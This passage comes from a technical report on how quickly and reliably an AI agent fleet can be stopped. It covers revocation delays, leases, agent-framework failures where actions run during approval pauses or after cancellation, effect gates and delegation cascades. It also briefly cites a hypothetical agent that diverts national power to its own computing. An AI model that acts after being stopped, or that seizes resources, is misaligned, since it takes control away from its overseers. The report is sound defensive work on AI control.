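| Gateway polls every 30 seconds; payments service accepts 60-second tokens directly | 60 seconds | 30 | €1,200 |
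| Gateway polls every 30 seconds; payments service accepts refunds only from the gateway | 30 seconds | 15 | €600 |

Making the gateway poll every five seconds would not shorten the stop time in the first arrangement, because the tokens' lifetime sets the limit. An engineer who tested only the gateway would report a stop time of 30 seconds and miss the other 14 and a half minutes. If the issuer also polled every 30 seconds, it could issue a token just before reading the suspension. The slowest path would then take 930 seconds, enough for 465 refunds worth €18,600.

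For 100 agents, shortening token lifetimes from 15 minutes to 60 seconds would increase the issuer's load from about seven renewals a minute to about 100, which is small for most services. Closing the direct route is better still, although the payments provider may not support it.

The calculation also assumes a steady rate of refunds. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the problem as the agent's speed multiplied by how long its authority lasts after the stop. If a fault made the retailer's fleet work ten times as fast, 60-second tokens would allow 300 refunds after the stop, worth €12,000. Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a set number of uses. A token good for 30 refunds allows at most 30 after the stop, however fast the agent works.

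In Parakhin's simulation, an agent kept performing 100 actions per tick, an abstract unit of time, after its credential was withdrawn. It performed 500 unauthorised actions when the authority pushed the revocation with a five-tick delay, 2,400 with a check every 23 ticks, 6,000 with a 60-tick lease, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. These figures mostly confirm the arithmetic, since the simulated agent worked at a constant speed. The 2,400 figure is also based on a network delay of one tick, although the scenario specifies five. With five, Parakhin's formula gives 2,800.

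South also recommends use limits in case revocation arrives late. The retailer would have to count uses somewhere the agents cannot alter. Each credential has its own allowance, so a hundred agents with 30 uses each could still issue 3,000 refunds. Lower limits also add overhead, since 2 per cent of actions require a renewal with a 50-use credential and 10 per cent with a 10-use credential. Parakhin warns that a compromised agent might spend its remaining uses on the most harmful actions, so the retailer still needs its limit on the size of each refund.

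### When the gateway cannot read the status

Suppose the connection between the gateway and the status database breaks at 13:55, five minutes before the employee presses the switch. A gateway that fails open continues to allow refunds when it cannot read the status. The suspension doesn't reach it, so the stop time has no upper limit, and the retailer keeps paying out €72,000 an hour until someone repairs the connection or closes the route elsewhere. A gateway that fails closed refuses all refunds as soon as it has no valid status, including those that customers are owed.

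For refunds, failing closed is better because a delayed refund costs the retailer less than a fraudulent one. *Sovereign Execution Broker* also gives a security reason for failing closed in its own design. If the broker failed open, an attacker could keep using a revoked approval by cutting the broker off from the revocation service. In a simulated network failure, the prototype's cached status expired after five seconds, and the prototype then rejected all 1,000 test requests.

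If the broker goes down, no agent can change anything, so the control itself can halt the business. The design therefore gives authorised people a separate emergency route, with its own credentials and a permanent record of every use. The retailer could likewise let trained staff issue urgent refunds by hand, as long as the agents cannot use that route.

The response to a fault can vary by action. The retailer could let order lookups fail open, because continuing to tell customers when their parcels will arrive does little harm, and make refunds fail closed. The gateway should then block refunds when it receives an error message, an empty reply or an outdated reading, as it already does for any status it doesn't recognise.

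### Leases and network splits

To fail closed, the gateway needs a limit on how long it may rely on the last status it read. A lease sets this limit by allowing the gateway to pass refunds only while the status service keeps renewing its permission.

Leases are most useful in a network split, when a failed connection leaves the systems on both sides running but unable to communicate. Suppose the gateway holds a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds. If the network splits, the employee's suspension can't reach the gateway, but the gateway still stops passing refunds within 60 seconds of its last renewal. At most 30 refunds, worth €1,200, can go through the gateway after the suspension. A 60-second token gives the same limit because it is a lease held by an agent instead of the gateway.

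The lease also runs out during an ordinary outage. If the status service crashes, the gateway starts refusing refunds 40 to 60 seconds later, depending on when it last renewed, even though nobody has suspended the fleet. Every other healthy system that depends on the service for its lease stops too. A ten-minute lease would keep them all running through most restarts, but in a network split it would allow up to 300 refunds, worth €12,000 in total, after a stop.

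With the 60-second lease, a ten-minute outage of the status service would delay about 275 refunds. Most of those customers would just be paid a little late, so the short lease suits the retailer, particularly if it runs several copies of the status service. A system that routes emergency calls might need a longer lease or a substitute that takes over when the lease expires.

The two sides also have to agree on when a lease has ended. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, makes the lease expire first on the machine that holds it. The machine sends a regular signal to the coordinator that grants leases. When it receives a lease in reply, it counts the duration from when it sent the signal and subtracts a safety margin. Suppose the machine sends the signal at 14:00:00, the coordinator grants 60 seconds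 at 14:00:01, and the reply arrives at 14:00:02. The coordinator's expiry time is 14:01:01. If the machine counted from the reply, its own would be 14:01:02, a second too late. Counting from the signal with a two-second margin gives 14:00:58.

The machine uses a clock that only measures elapsed time, so a correction to the time of day cannot extend the lease. When its lease is about to expire, it signals every coordinator it can reach, so one faulty coordinator cannot stop it by failing to respond. The design requires a current lease only for irreversible actions and always allows reversible ones. At the retailer, an expired lease would block refunds but still let agents draft replies for staff to review.

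### Why receipt of a revocation is not completion

Even with well-chosen enforcement points and intervals, the retailer needs to know whether a particular stop has worked, and a delivery confirmation can be misleading. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers eight tool gateways that get their instructions through two receivers, each serving four gateways. Both receivers acknowledge and store a revocation, but one cannot pass it on to its gateways. The sender's records show a successful delivery while those four gateways continue to allow the agent's actions.

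Liu and colleagues propose a contract that separates six stages, from the decision to its result. The right-hand column applies it to the retailer.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The status record reads "suspended" |
| C1 | The sender has placed a signed message in its queue | The queue contains the message |
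| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The sender has an "accepted" reply |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message | The receiver's database contains it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing and issued a receipt | All three gateways have sent receipts |
| C5 | No covered effect has occurred through any gateway during a stated period | The payments service's own records show no refunds from the fleet |

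A revocation is complete only if C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every listed gateway. C1 to C3 help engineers find where a message got stuck. The evidence for C5 must come from a source independent of the gateways' replies, because a gateway may report a refusal while the action still takes effect.

Evidence from the earlier stages, C0 to C3, cannot establish that a status change is complete. Suppose that evidence is identical in two cases. In the first, every gateway refuses the agent's calls. In the second, one gateway never receives the change, and a call takes effect. Any rule that uses only the shared evidence must produce the same result in both cases. If the result is "complete", it is wrong in the second case, and if it is "not complete", the rule can never confirm the first. Confirming completion therefore requires evidence from later stages or a stronger guarantee, such as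 gateways that fail closed.

The main test used 16 cloud servers with eight gateways, and Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent the revocation message. The researchers blocked only the connections from one receiver to its four gateways. That receiver still stored the message and returned the HTTP status code for "accepted", the same reply that AI Agent Assembly's placeholder commands gave. However, 112 of 225 calls (49.78 per cent) still created files or database entries. No calls did so under normal delivery or after the researchers removed the block. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a separately built set of servers.

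The test shows where the failure can occur, and that it can occur even when every delivery signal indicates success. The percentage doesn't estimate how often revocations fail, because it follows from the test's layout: the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four isolated gateways. They repeated the test with a different policy engine and a different tool to create the fault, this time cutting off only the engine that controlled file operations. All 112 file calls got through, and the other engine denied all 113 database calls.

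A further experiment tested a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked the agent's access after its first tool call. With normal delivery, it made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways denied all of them. With the fault, it made 344 more calls across 20 runs. All of them went through, causing 145 changes. The agent passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, including those without a revocation, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that do their jobs well. It does show that the problem persists when an agent chooses each call based on the last result.

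In the tests, a receiver that polled for its messages got the revocation, and its gateway enforced it. But polling the message queue could not recover a pushed message that the receiver had already acknowledged, because the sender no longer counted it as pending. As a backup for push, the retailer's gateways should therefore poll the current status rather than a queue of undelivered messages.

Liu and colleagues also modelled ten ways of spreading revocations to 1,000 gateways, with direct delivery blocked to a fifth of them. Checking the status at every request, and refusing the call if the check failed, reduced availability for legitimate calls by 20 per cent. Two methods met all the study's criteria: pushing revocations to gateways, with other gateways repairing missed deliveries, let through an average of 0.9 unauthorised calls per gateway, and polling a signed log let through about 51.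 When the block affected half the gateways, only the repair method of these two exceeded the study's message limit. The retailer has only three gateways, so the extra messages would hardly matter.

The researchers built a monitor that reports each revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. They tested it on eight of their own test cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that treated a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly confirmed the other seven. A rule that accepted receipts from every gateway wrongly confirmed five, because calls could still have taken effect or the observation period might not have ended. The monitor wrongly confirmed none. A late receipt does not erase a violation the monitor has already recorded, so a refund that went out during the delay stays on the record.

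The monitor's verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that someone listed in advance. If the retailer has forgotten a route to the payments service, receipts from three other gateways won't show it. The payments service's own records might, if the retailer watches them for long enough. One clean minute is not enough when tokens last 15 minutes, because an agent could still use one in the fourteenth minute.

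## Actions already under way when the stop arrives

When an employee suspends the refund fleet, some refunds are already in progress. One agent may be waiting for a supervisor's approval, another may have sent a request and not received a reply, and a third may be about to retry a request that timed out. These in-flight actions make up the remainder, R, in the stop-time formula. The agent framework, the software library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools, pauses calls for approval and cancels them, largely determines what happens to these actions.

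Sajjad Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a preprint published in July and revised in August, tests whether six such frameworks stop everything that their controls appear to stop. Khan holds them to four conditions, in which a run is one execution of an agent's task:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that the operator meant to control takes place.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes place.
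3. Resuming a paused run repeats nothing that it had already done.
4. Once the framework has reported a run as cancelled or timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

Every framework broke at least one of them.

### A parallel refund during an approval pause

Suppose the retailer wants a supervisor to approve any case that includes a refund above €200. A customer complains about a television and its delivery, and a single reply from the model contains two refund requests, €300 for the television and €40 for the delivery. The framework runs them as parallel branches. The €300 branch stops at the approval request. The €40 branch has no approval request, so it pays the refund. The framework reports that the run has paused only after this payment. The supervisor recognises the customer from an earlier fraud and rejects the case, but the customer has already received the €40.

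A reader of the documentation for the LangGraph framework might not expect this. LangChain's guide *Interrupts* describes the approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution" until someone responds, and "graph" is LangGraph's term for the whole workflow.

A faster supervisor would not have saved the €40. Khan tested five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each. The parallel action took place during the pause in all 100 runs. In a separate demonstration, the parallel action was a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

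LangGraph runs a workflow in steps. All the branches that are ready run together, and the next step begins when they have finished. An approval request stops the next step from starting but does not stop the rest of the current one. To test this, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight nodes (units of work), each with one approval request and up to three actions that had an effect. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval request on its own branch.

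The sweep suggests that LangGraph users have a simple remedy in putting the approval request in an earlier step than every refund it should cover. LangGraph did withhold any action that the workflow placed behind the approval request, and only the action alongside the request ran. The control therefore worked if the retailer only wanted someone to approve the €300 refund, but failed if it wanted nobody to pay this customer until a supervisor had looked at the case. Khan accepts that some of these behaviours may be intended and leaves that judgement to the maintainers.

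Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, found another way for a rejected action to run. They tested Deep Agents, LangChain's agent software built on LangGraph. One of its approval modes asks for approval of all the tool calls in a model's reply at once and records a rejection only as a message. A routing step then reads the message and withholds the call. The researchers wrote an extension that skipped this step by sending calls directly to the tools, which the software allows. The approval failed in four of the six workflows that used this shortcut. Three calls ran before anyone could answer, and one ran after the rejection had arrived. A second mode, which applies the answer at the point where each call runs, worked in all nine of its workflows.

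*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that can no longer change the action. It recommends tracing a rejected action along every path to see whether the rejection blocks them all. The risk of a late approval step is also a reason to check for approval immediately before an action takes effect.

Approvals can also arrive after the stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a request that stays on the supervisor's screen after someone stops the run, so a late click on "Allow" still carries out the step. If the retailer suspends the fleet at 14:00, a supervisor could still find an old €300 refund request waiting at 14:20. The stop should withdraw all open requests, and the gateway should check the fleet's status even when a refund has a valid approval.

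### A repeated refund on resume

Now suppose an engineer puts both refunds in one node. The node pays €40 for the delivery and then asks for approval of the €300. When the supervisor approves, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it paused. It pays the €40 again, reaches the approval request, finds the supervisor's answer and pays the €300. The customer receives €380 instead of €340.

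LangChain's documentation explains that all the code before the approval request runs again when the run resumes. Khan reproduced the repeated action in LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK did not repeat the action, because they keep a record of completed work and use it when resuming.

Xia and colleagues independently confirmed the problem in Deep Agents 0.7.28 on a program-editing task. When they put a completed edit in the same task as one awaiting approval, resuming repeated the completed edit, whether the pending edit was approved or rejected. After an approval, the duplicate change stopped the program from compiling. When each edit ran as a separate task with its own saved result, no edit was repeated and the program passed all 390 of its tests. LangGraph's documentation warns against grouping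 actions this way, and the retailer can avoid this failure by giving each refund its own node.

Putting actions in separate nodes doesn't prevent repeated actions if the framework loses its record of the result. Khan reported to LangGraph's maintainers that a crash at a particular point during saving could make a finished node run again, even in the setting meant to save each step before continuing. The same crash caused a repeat on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the problem, and contributors proposed three fixes.

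### A refund that outlives cancellation

An agent requests a refund from the payments service, which takes four seconds to respond. One second after the request, an employee cancels the run and the framework reports it as cancelled, but the refund still goes through three seconds later.

Khan found that actions could take effect after cancellation in all six frameworks. The cause is often a worker thread, a separate line of execution that a program uses to do slow work without holding up the rest. Cancelling the run makes the main program stop waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. Tools written as asynchronous Python code, which pauses at defined points and can be cancelled there, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt such an operation once it has begun.

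The person pressing "cancel" usually can't tell whether the running tool supports cancellation. *Agentao* (2026), a design for running agents inside other software, passes cancellation signals only to the tools that support them. It then records an ending for every call it started, so none appears unfinished in the log. That entry shows only that the framework has closed its record of the call, so the retailer still has to ask the payments service whether the money moved.

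A stop button may not even cancel the run. LangChain's web toolkit for LangGraph has a stop command that disconnects the user's screen from the run and, by default, also cancels the run on the server. If developers turn off the server cancellation, the screen stops updating but the agent keeps working.

### A refund that outlives its timeout

A timeout is an automatic cancellation. Suppose the retailer's refund requests time out after 30 seconds. The payments service is overloaded and doesn't respond in time, so the agent tries again. The first refund goes through at 34 seconds and the second at 50 seconds, so the customer receives €80 instead of €40.

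Khan tested how six frameworks handle deadlines. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program, and the action still took effect after the timeout. The action also took effect after the timeout in LangGraph.js. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools correctly and rejected timeouts on tools it could not interrupt. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline.

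Calls to the model itself have the same weakness. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that large model services have returned timeout errors for requests that their servers later completed. OpenAI's Python library retries a timed-out request twice by default. A duplicate answer from a model wastes computing time, but a duplicate refund costs €40, so the retailer's payment tools should not inherit the retry settings of its model calls.

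After a timeout, the agent needs to be told that the state of the refund is unknown. If it reads "did not run" instead, it will probably try again or promise the customer a new refund. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests separate messages for an action that nobody refused, one that did not run and one that did not finish. *Agentao* tells the model not to retry a cancelled call by other means. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which concerns duplicate actions by agents, instructs the agent in its experiments to finish by listing the operations whose outcome it is unsure about. Staff at the retailer could check such a list against the payments service's records.

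| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval pause | Resume repeats an action | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, with an external deadline |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if asynchronous | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
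| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, with an external deadline |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not comparable: people review only after the tool has run | Not tested | Yes | No, but the timeout report waits for the action to land |

### How often models trigger the parallel failure

The parallel failure can occur only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan first gave models ten invented tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same reply. GPT-4o did so in 14 per cent of the runs in which it used the sensitive tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. The rate varied greatly between tasks. GPT-4o's rate was 75 per cent on one clean-up task and zero on a transfer task where Claude did combine the two requests.

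Khan then tested four live models in LangGraph 1.2.7 on three tasks that tended to produce such replies. The sensitive action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. With GPT-4o, this also happened in 121 of 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js.

The 215 cases measure how often four models batch their requests on tasks chosen for that purpose. They don't show how often a carefully built refund fleet would pay too early. Whenever a model requested the actions together, the sensitive one ran during the pause, because the test workflow put it on a different branch from the approval request. Judging by the random sweep, the action would have waited if it had come after the approval request on the same branch.

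The gap stayed latent in more ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a retailer and an airline. Across 431 turns with tool calls, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 replies that included a sensitive action combined it with a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o requested two or more sensitive actions at once in 9 of its 52 such replies, which is arguably worse, while Claude never did.

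The retailer can't rely on this habit, because some tasks can lead an agent to request several actions at once. When Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as publishing a change and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 retail tasks need at least two actions that change something. For example, if the agent requests a refund and a confirmation email together and only the refund waits for approval, the customer may read that the money is on its way before the supervisor rejects the refund.

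### Why saved progress solves only one of the four

An engineer at the retailer might propose moving the fleet to a durable-execution engine, software that records each completed step so that a long task can survive a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, the most commonly suggested engine, using server version 1.31.2.

Temporal passed the resume test. Khan shut down the program running the task, delivered the approval and had a new program rebuild the task from its history. Temporal returned the recorded action's saved result instead of running the action again.

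The other three behaviours were much the same as in the agent frameworks. A parallel action ran while the task was waiting for approval, though Temporal never suggests in its documentation that the action would wait. A blocking action took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same action sent heartbeats, which are regular signals that let Temporal deliver a cancellation, it stopped without changing anything. An action that overran its deadline also finished after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal documents this behaviour.

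A progress record shows what has already happened, but it doesn't stop an action that is still running. To do that, the retailer would need a control at the point where the action reaches the outside world.

### A gate at the point of effect

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must ask before it acts. The tool submits the identity of the run, a key that names the action and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies its rules in a fixed order:

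1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The first rule is a fence at the point where effects are accepted, and it rejects anything sent under withdrawn authority. In the cancellation example, the worker thread may still be running at 14:00:04, but if it doesn't request permission until then, the gate rejects the request. The second rule stops a restarted node from paying the €40 again. The third and fourth rules cover the television case, provided that the retailer marks both refunds as needing approval. The gate doesn't pause the rest of the run, so an agent can look up an order while its refund is pending.

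In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure in the table above, and none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause. Adding the gate to a Python framework took a 22-line wrapper, plus the work of finding every tool that needs one. In 20 τ-bench retail conversations, which lasted more than 30 seconds, the gate released all 20 legitimate actions and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each action. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, the delay is about 10 milliseconds for a single client. Neither delay matters at the retailer's volume, and the retailer should choose the slower setting because the gate's cancellations, like the status record, must survive a crash.

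Choosing the keys takes more thought than the wrapper does. If an agent creates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect duplicates. If one key covers all refunds on an order, the gate blocks a second, legitimate refund in the same run. A key made from the order number and the returned item would avoid both problems. However, the gate stores keys separately for each run. If the retailer restarts its agents after a stop and they begin the same customer's case as a new run, the gate will treat a repeat of the earlier refund as a new one. The payments service should therefore check for duplicates too, using a key that stays the same across runs.

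The second rule can also leave a customer unpaid. Suppose the gate releases a refund and the agent's program crashes before sending it. When the program restarts and repeats the request, the gate rejects it as a duplicate. For payments, this failure is better than paying twice, because the customer will report a missing refund but may not report an extra one. Staff still need to compare the gate's releases with the payments actually sent.

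*ZeroGate* (2026) describes a gate that compares a signed approval with the outgoing request, so an approval for €40 could not authorise a payment of €400. The gate also marks the approval as used before sending anything. *Airlock* (2026), which concerns containing faults in groups of agents, describes a gateway that checks for stops as it commits each effect. Commits and stops use the same lock, so every effect falls either before the stop or after it. When the gateway confirms a stop, it gives a position in its log after which no blocked effect may appear. The retailer could use such a log to list exactly which refunds went through before the stop, instead of inferring this from clocks on several servers.

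All of this depends on complete mediation. If a developer adds a new payment tool and forgets the wrapper, the tool makes payments without the check. Khan's stronger version uses Linux to prevent tool programs from connecting to anything except the gate. A forgotten wrapper then causes an error that someone will notice, instead of a silent payment. However, the tests of this version used harmless local actions. A real refund has to reach the payments service, and a tool that can connect only to the gate cannot send it there, so the retailer would need its tool gateway to perform both the check and the payment.

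### Maintainers' responses and the strength of the evidence

LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged part of the problem. They opened an issue about a node that has two pending approval requests and runs again after only one is answered. They have merged a partial fix, and in January 2026 they closed three related bugs together, but the general issue was still open as a possible enhancement when Khan checked in July. LangChain now tells developers to match each reply to its request's identifier when several branches make requests at once. This keeps a reply from reaching the wrong request, but it doesn't hold back a parallel branch that makes no request.

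Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found thirteen reports by other people of closely related failures. Six involved work that was repeated when a run resumed, five involved approval requests on parallel branches, and two involved runs that continued after cancellation. None described a harmful action that took place while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Operators may not notice such cases, or may blame the tool, but the lack of reports is also consistent with the τ-bench result that the parallel failure is rare in ordinary use.

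The evidence is strongest for actions that repeat on resume, because the vendor documents them, users have reported them and Xia and colleagues reproduced them. It is also good for actions that continue after a cancellation or timeout, a problem programmers have known about in other software for decades. For the parallel failure, the mechanism in LangGraph is clear, but the comparison across frameworks comes from a single-author preprint by Khan, who also built the repair and chose the tests it passes. Khan repeated the framework tests in at least three computing environments, but this is not independent replication.

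Khan proved that a simplified model of SoundGate obeys its rules, and compared the model with the working code over 12 million random operations without finding a difference. The checking exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice, but it does not prove that the working code is correct. The framework results apply only to particular versions, and a maintainer could fix or reintroduce any of these behaviours in the next release, so the retailer should run the four tests on its own installation after each upgrade.

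### Draining, aborting and compensating

Once the fence is in place, someone has to decide what to do with unfinished work. The fleet can drain, finishing the work already under way, as it does before planned maintenance. Alternatively, the retailer can abort the work, refusing everything that has not yet reached the payments service. Compensating means taking a new action to offset a completed one, such as recovering an overpayment or sending a correction after a mistaken email.

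The choice between draining and aborting depends on how much of the remaining work is likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent has 40 refunds left in a batch, worth €1,600 in total, and sorting out each interrupted refund by hand costs the retailer €3 in staff time, so aborting costs €120. If a share *f* of the refunds is fraudulent and the money can't be recovered, draining costs *f* × €1,600. Aborting is cheaper once *f* exceeds 7.5 per cent. If the retailer can usually recover half of a fraudulent payment, the threshold rises to 15 per cent.

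Nobody knows *f* in a real emergency, and it may well be high, so aborting is the right default for a kill switch. Draining may be acceptable for a fault unrelated to payments. As in a category 1 stop, the retailer can abort every unsent refund and still let separate software record those already paid.

| State of the refund when the stop arrives | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| Planned by the agent, not yet sent | Refuse it at the gateway and keep the request for review |
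| Waiting for approval | Withdraw the approval request and require a new one after restart |
| Sent, with no reply yet | Do not resend; look it up at the payments service until the result is known |
| Paid, but missing from the customer's file | Complete the record without using the suspended agent |
| Paid in error | Start a recovery through staff with their own access |

Some systems are dangerous to abort. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take several days to regain capacity. The operator of such a system needs both a way to stop it and a plan for recovering from the stop.

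Compensation starts with an accurate list of what the agent did. The agent's account is a poor source, because the agent may have lost its memory in the stop or recorded a refund as failed when the request had only timed out. The payments service's records show which refunds went out. Each charge to recover a mistaken refund also needs its own idempotency key, or a retry could charge the customer twice.

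Some actions can't be effectively reversed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* treats an email as irreversible in its test tasks, and sending a correction doesn't erase what the recipient has already read. A payment is often just as hard to reverse. Once the payments service has paid a refund, the money and the record of it belong to other organisations, which do not read the retailer's status field. Getting the money back takes a second transaction, which the customer or a bank may refuse. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of an agent that sells an investor's portfolio before the investor can react. A later stop prevents further sales, but buying everything back means paying the market price at that time.

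Khan makes the same point about SoundGate, which can't recall a released payment that another company is processing. Splitting a payment into stages helps a little. Some card payments have an authorisation, which reserves the money, followed by a capture, which collects it. A gate can check each stage separately and block the capture after a stop, but someone then has to cancel the reservation.

The retailer can make it possible to stop more refunds by delaying payment. If approved refunds waited ten minutes in a queue before going to the payments service, the queue would contain about 300 refunds, worth €12,000, at any moment, and a stop could hold them all. Customers used to waiting days for a card refund would hardly notice the delay. The fence would have to be at the exit of the queue, because refunds already in the queue would have passed every earlier check.

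## Delegated tasks, credentials and queued work

An agent's actions can take effect long after it has stopped. Suppose the retailer has a job that retries the fleet's failed refunds every night at 02:00. An employee suspends the fleet at 14:00 and terminates its programs, but nobody thinks of the job, which runs under a separate account. The gateway refuses refunds that carry the fleet's credential, but the job's refunds carry a different one, so they go through. If 90 refunds are waiting, €3,600 is paid out twelve hours after the fleet was stopped.

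In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use "carrier" to mean anything that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority after the agent is gone. Each kind of carrier needs a different remedy.

| Carrier | Example at the retailer | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated task | A courier company's agent is still checking a return | Proof that the task has ended, along with any tasks that the courier's agent handed on |
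| Derived credential | A token that an agent obtained by presenting the fleet's own token | Revocation or expiry of the derived token as well as the original |
| Queued message | A refund waiting in the payments service's queue | A check that refuses the fleet's old authority when the message leaves the queue |
| Scheduled job or trigger | The nightly retry, or a rule that pays when the warehouse scans a parcel | Disabling the trigger and dealing with whatever it has already started |
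| Reservation | €300 set aside for a refund but not yet paid | Cancelling the reservation or refusing the final payment |

### What a cancellation, an exit and a revoked token prove

After the stop, the employee may see that the fleet's programs have exited, that the issuer has revoked their tokens and that the courier's agent has acknowledged a cancellation. These are good signs, but they don't account for every carrier.

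A process exit proves that one program has ended. It doesn't show what happened to the messages, jobs and credentials that the program had already sent elsewhere. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that even on the same machine, a second program that the agent launched may keep running.

Once an issuer revokes a token, it no longer treats the token as valid, but some services may accept it until it expires. The agent may also have used the token before it was revoked to obtain another token, queue a job or make a reservation. If the payments service doesn't check the token again when it turns the reservation into a payment, revoking the token won't stop the payment.

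An acknowledged cancellation is the weakest evidence that a task has stopped. Two open protocols cover cancellation requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol connects agents to one another. Cancellation is cooperative in both, meaning the receiving side decides whether to stop.

*Tasks*, a Model Context Protocol extension for long-running work that was still a draft in September 2026, requires a server to acknowledge a cancel request but does not require it to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may finish normally. The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it has sent the request. If the retailer did that, it would lose the task's identifier, and nobody could look up how the refund had ended because the extension has no method for listing tasks. The retailer should keep every identifier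 until it knows the outcome.

Closing the connection is enough to cancel an ordinary tool call over the web. The Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July tells senders to do this when a request times out. The server should then stop processing, but the protocol allows for requests that a server cannot cancel. The sender gets no confirmation in either case.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* provides for an attempt to cancel a task but does not guarantee success. The caller learns slightly more than under MCP, because the remote agent returns the task's updated state, or an error if it can't cancel the task. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its A2A cancel command, adds that callers should expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. For the retailer, a lack of updates is weak evidence that the task has stopped, since the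 task could still be running without reporting.

Cooperative cancellation is a reasonable way to design a protocol, because the courier's agent may have triggered the refund a second before the cancel request arrived, and a promise to stop it would then be false. Zhu and Wang defend the design for this reason, and object only to treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped.

### Withdrawing one delegation

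When the retailer stops one agent, it also has to decide which of that agent's helpers should stop. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule. They draw delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it. The original sources of authority are the roots. An agent has authority as long as at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. Withdrawing a delegation e should therefore stop the agents that had such a path before and have none afterwards:

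T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that the roots can reach in graph G, and the backslash means "except those in".

Suppose the retailer directly authorises agent A, which handles refunds, and agent C, which runs the warehouse. A delegates checking damage photographs to B, and both B and C delegate parcel tracking to D. The retailer discovers that B accepts forged photographs, so it withdraws A's delegation to B.

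Before the withdrawal, authority reaches A, B, C and D. Afterwards it still reaches A, C and D, because the path through C is intact, so only B stops. A simple cascade would stop B and everything below it, including D, and the warehouse would lose its parcel tracking because of a fault in checking photographs.

The retailer has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If B had also allowed D to issue refunds and C had not, D would lose the right to issue refunds but keep the right to track parcels.

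When staff withdraw several delegations at once, the software needs to calculate their combined effect. Suppose the retailer withdraws A→B and C→D together. Withdrawing A→B alone stops only B. Withdrawing C→D alone stops no agents, because D still has authority through B. Software that calculated the two results separately and then combined them would stop B but leave D running without a valid delegation. Removing both delegations before recalculating stops B and D. In a simulation of 39,991 combined withdrawals, calculating the results separately missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases on average. This error is most likely to matter in an emergency, when staff withdraw many delegations at once.

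A cascade can also stop too few agents. If D belonged to the courier company and got its authority only through B, a cascade limited to the retailer's own systems would stop B but leave D running.

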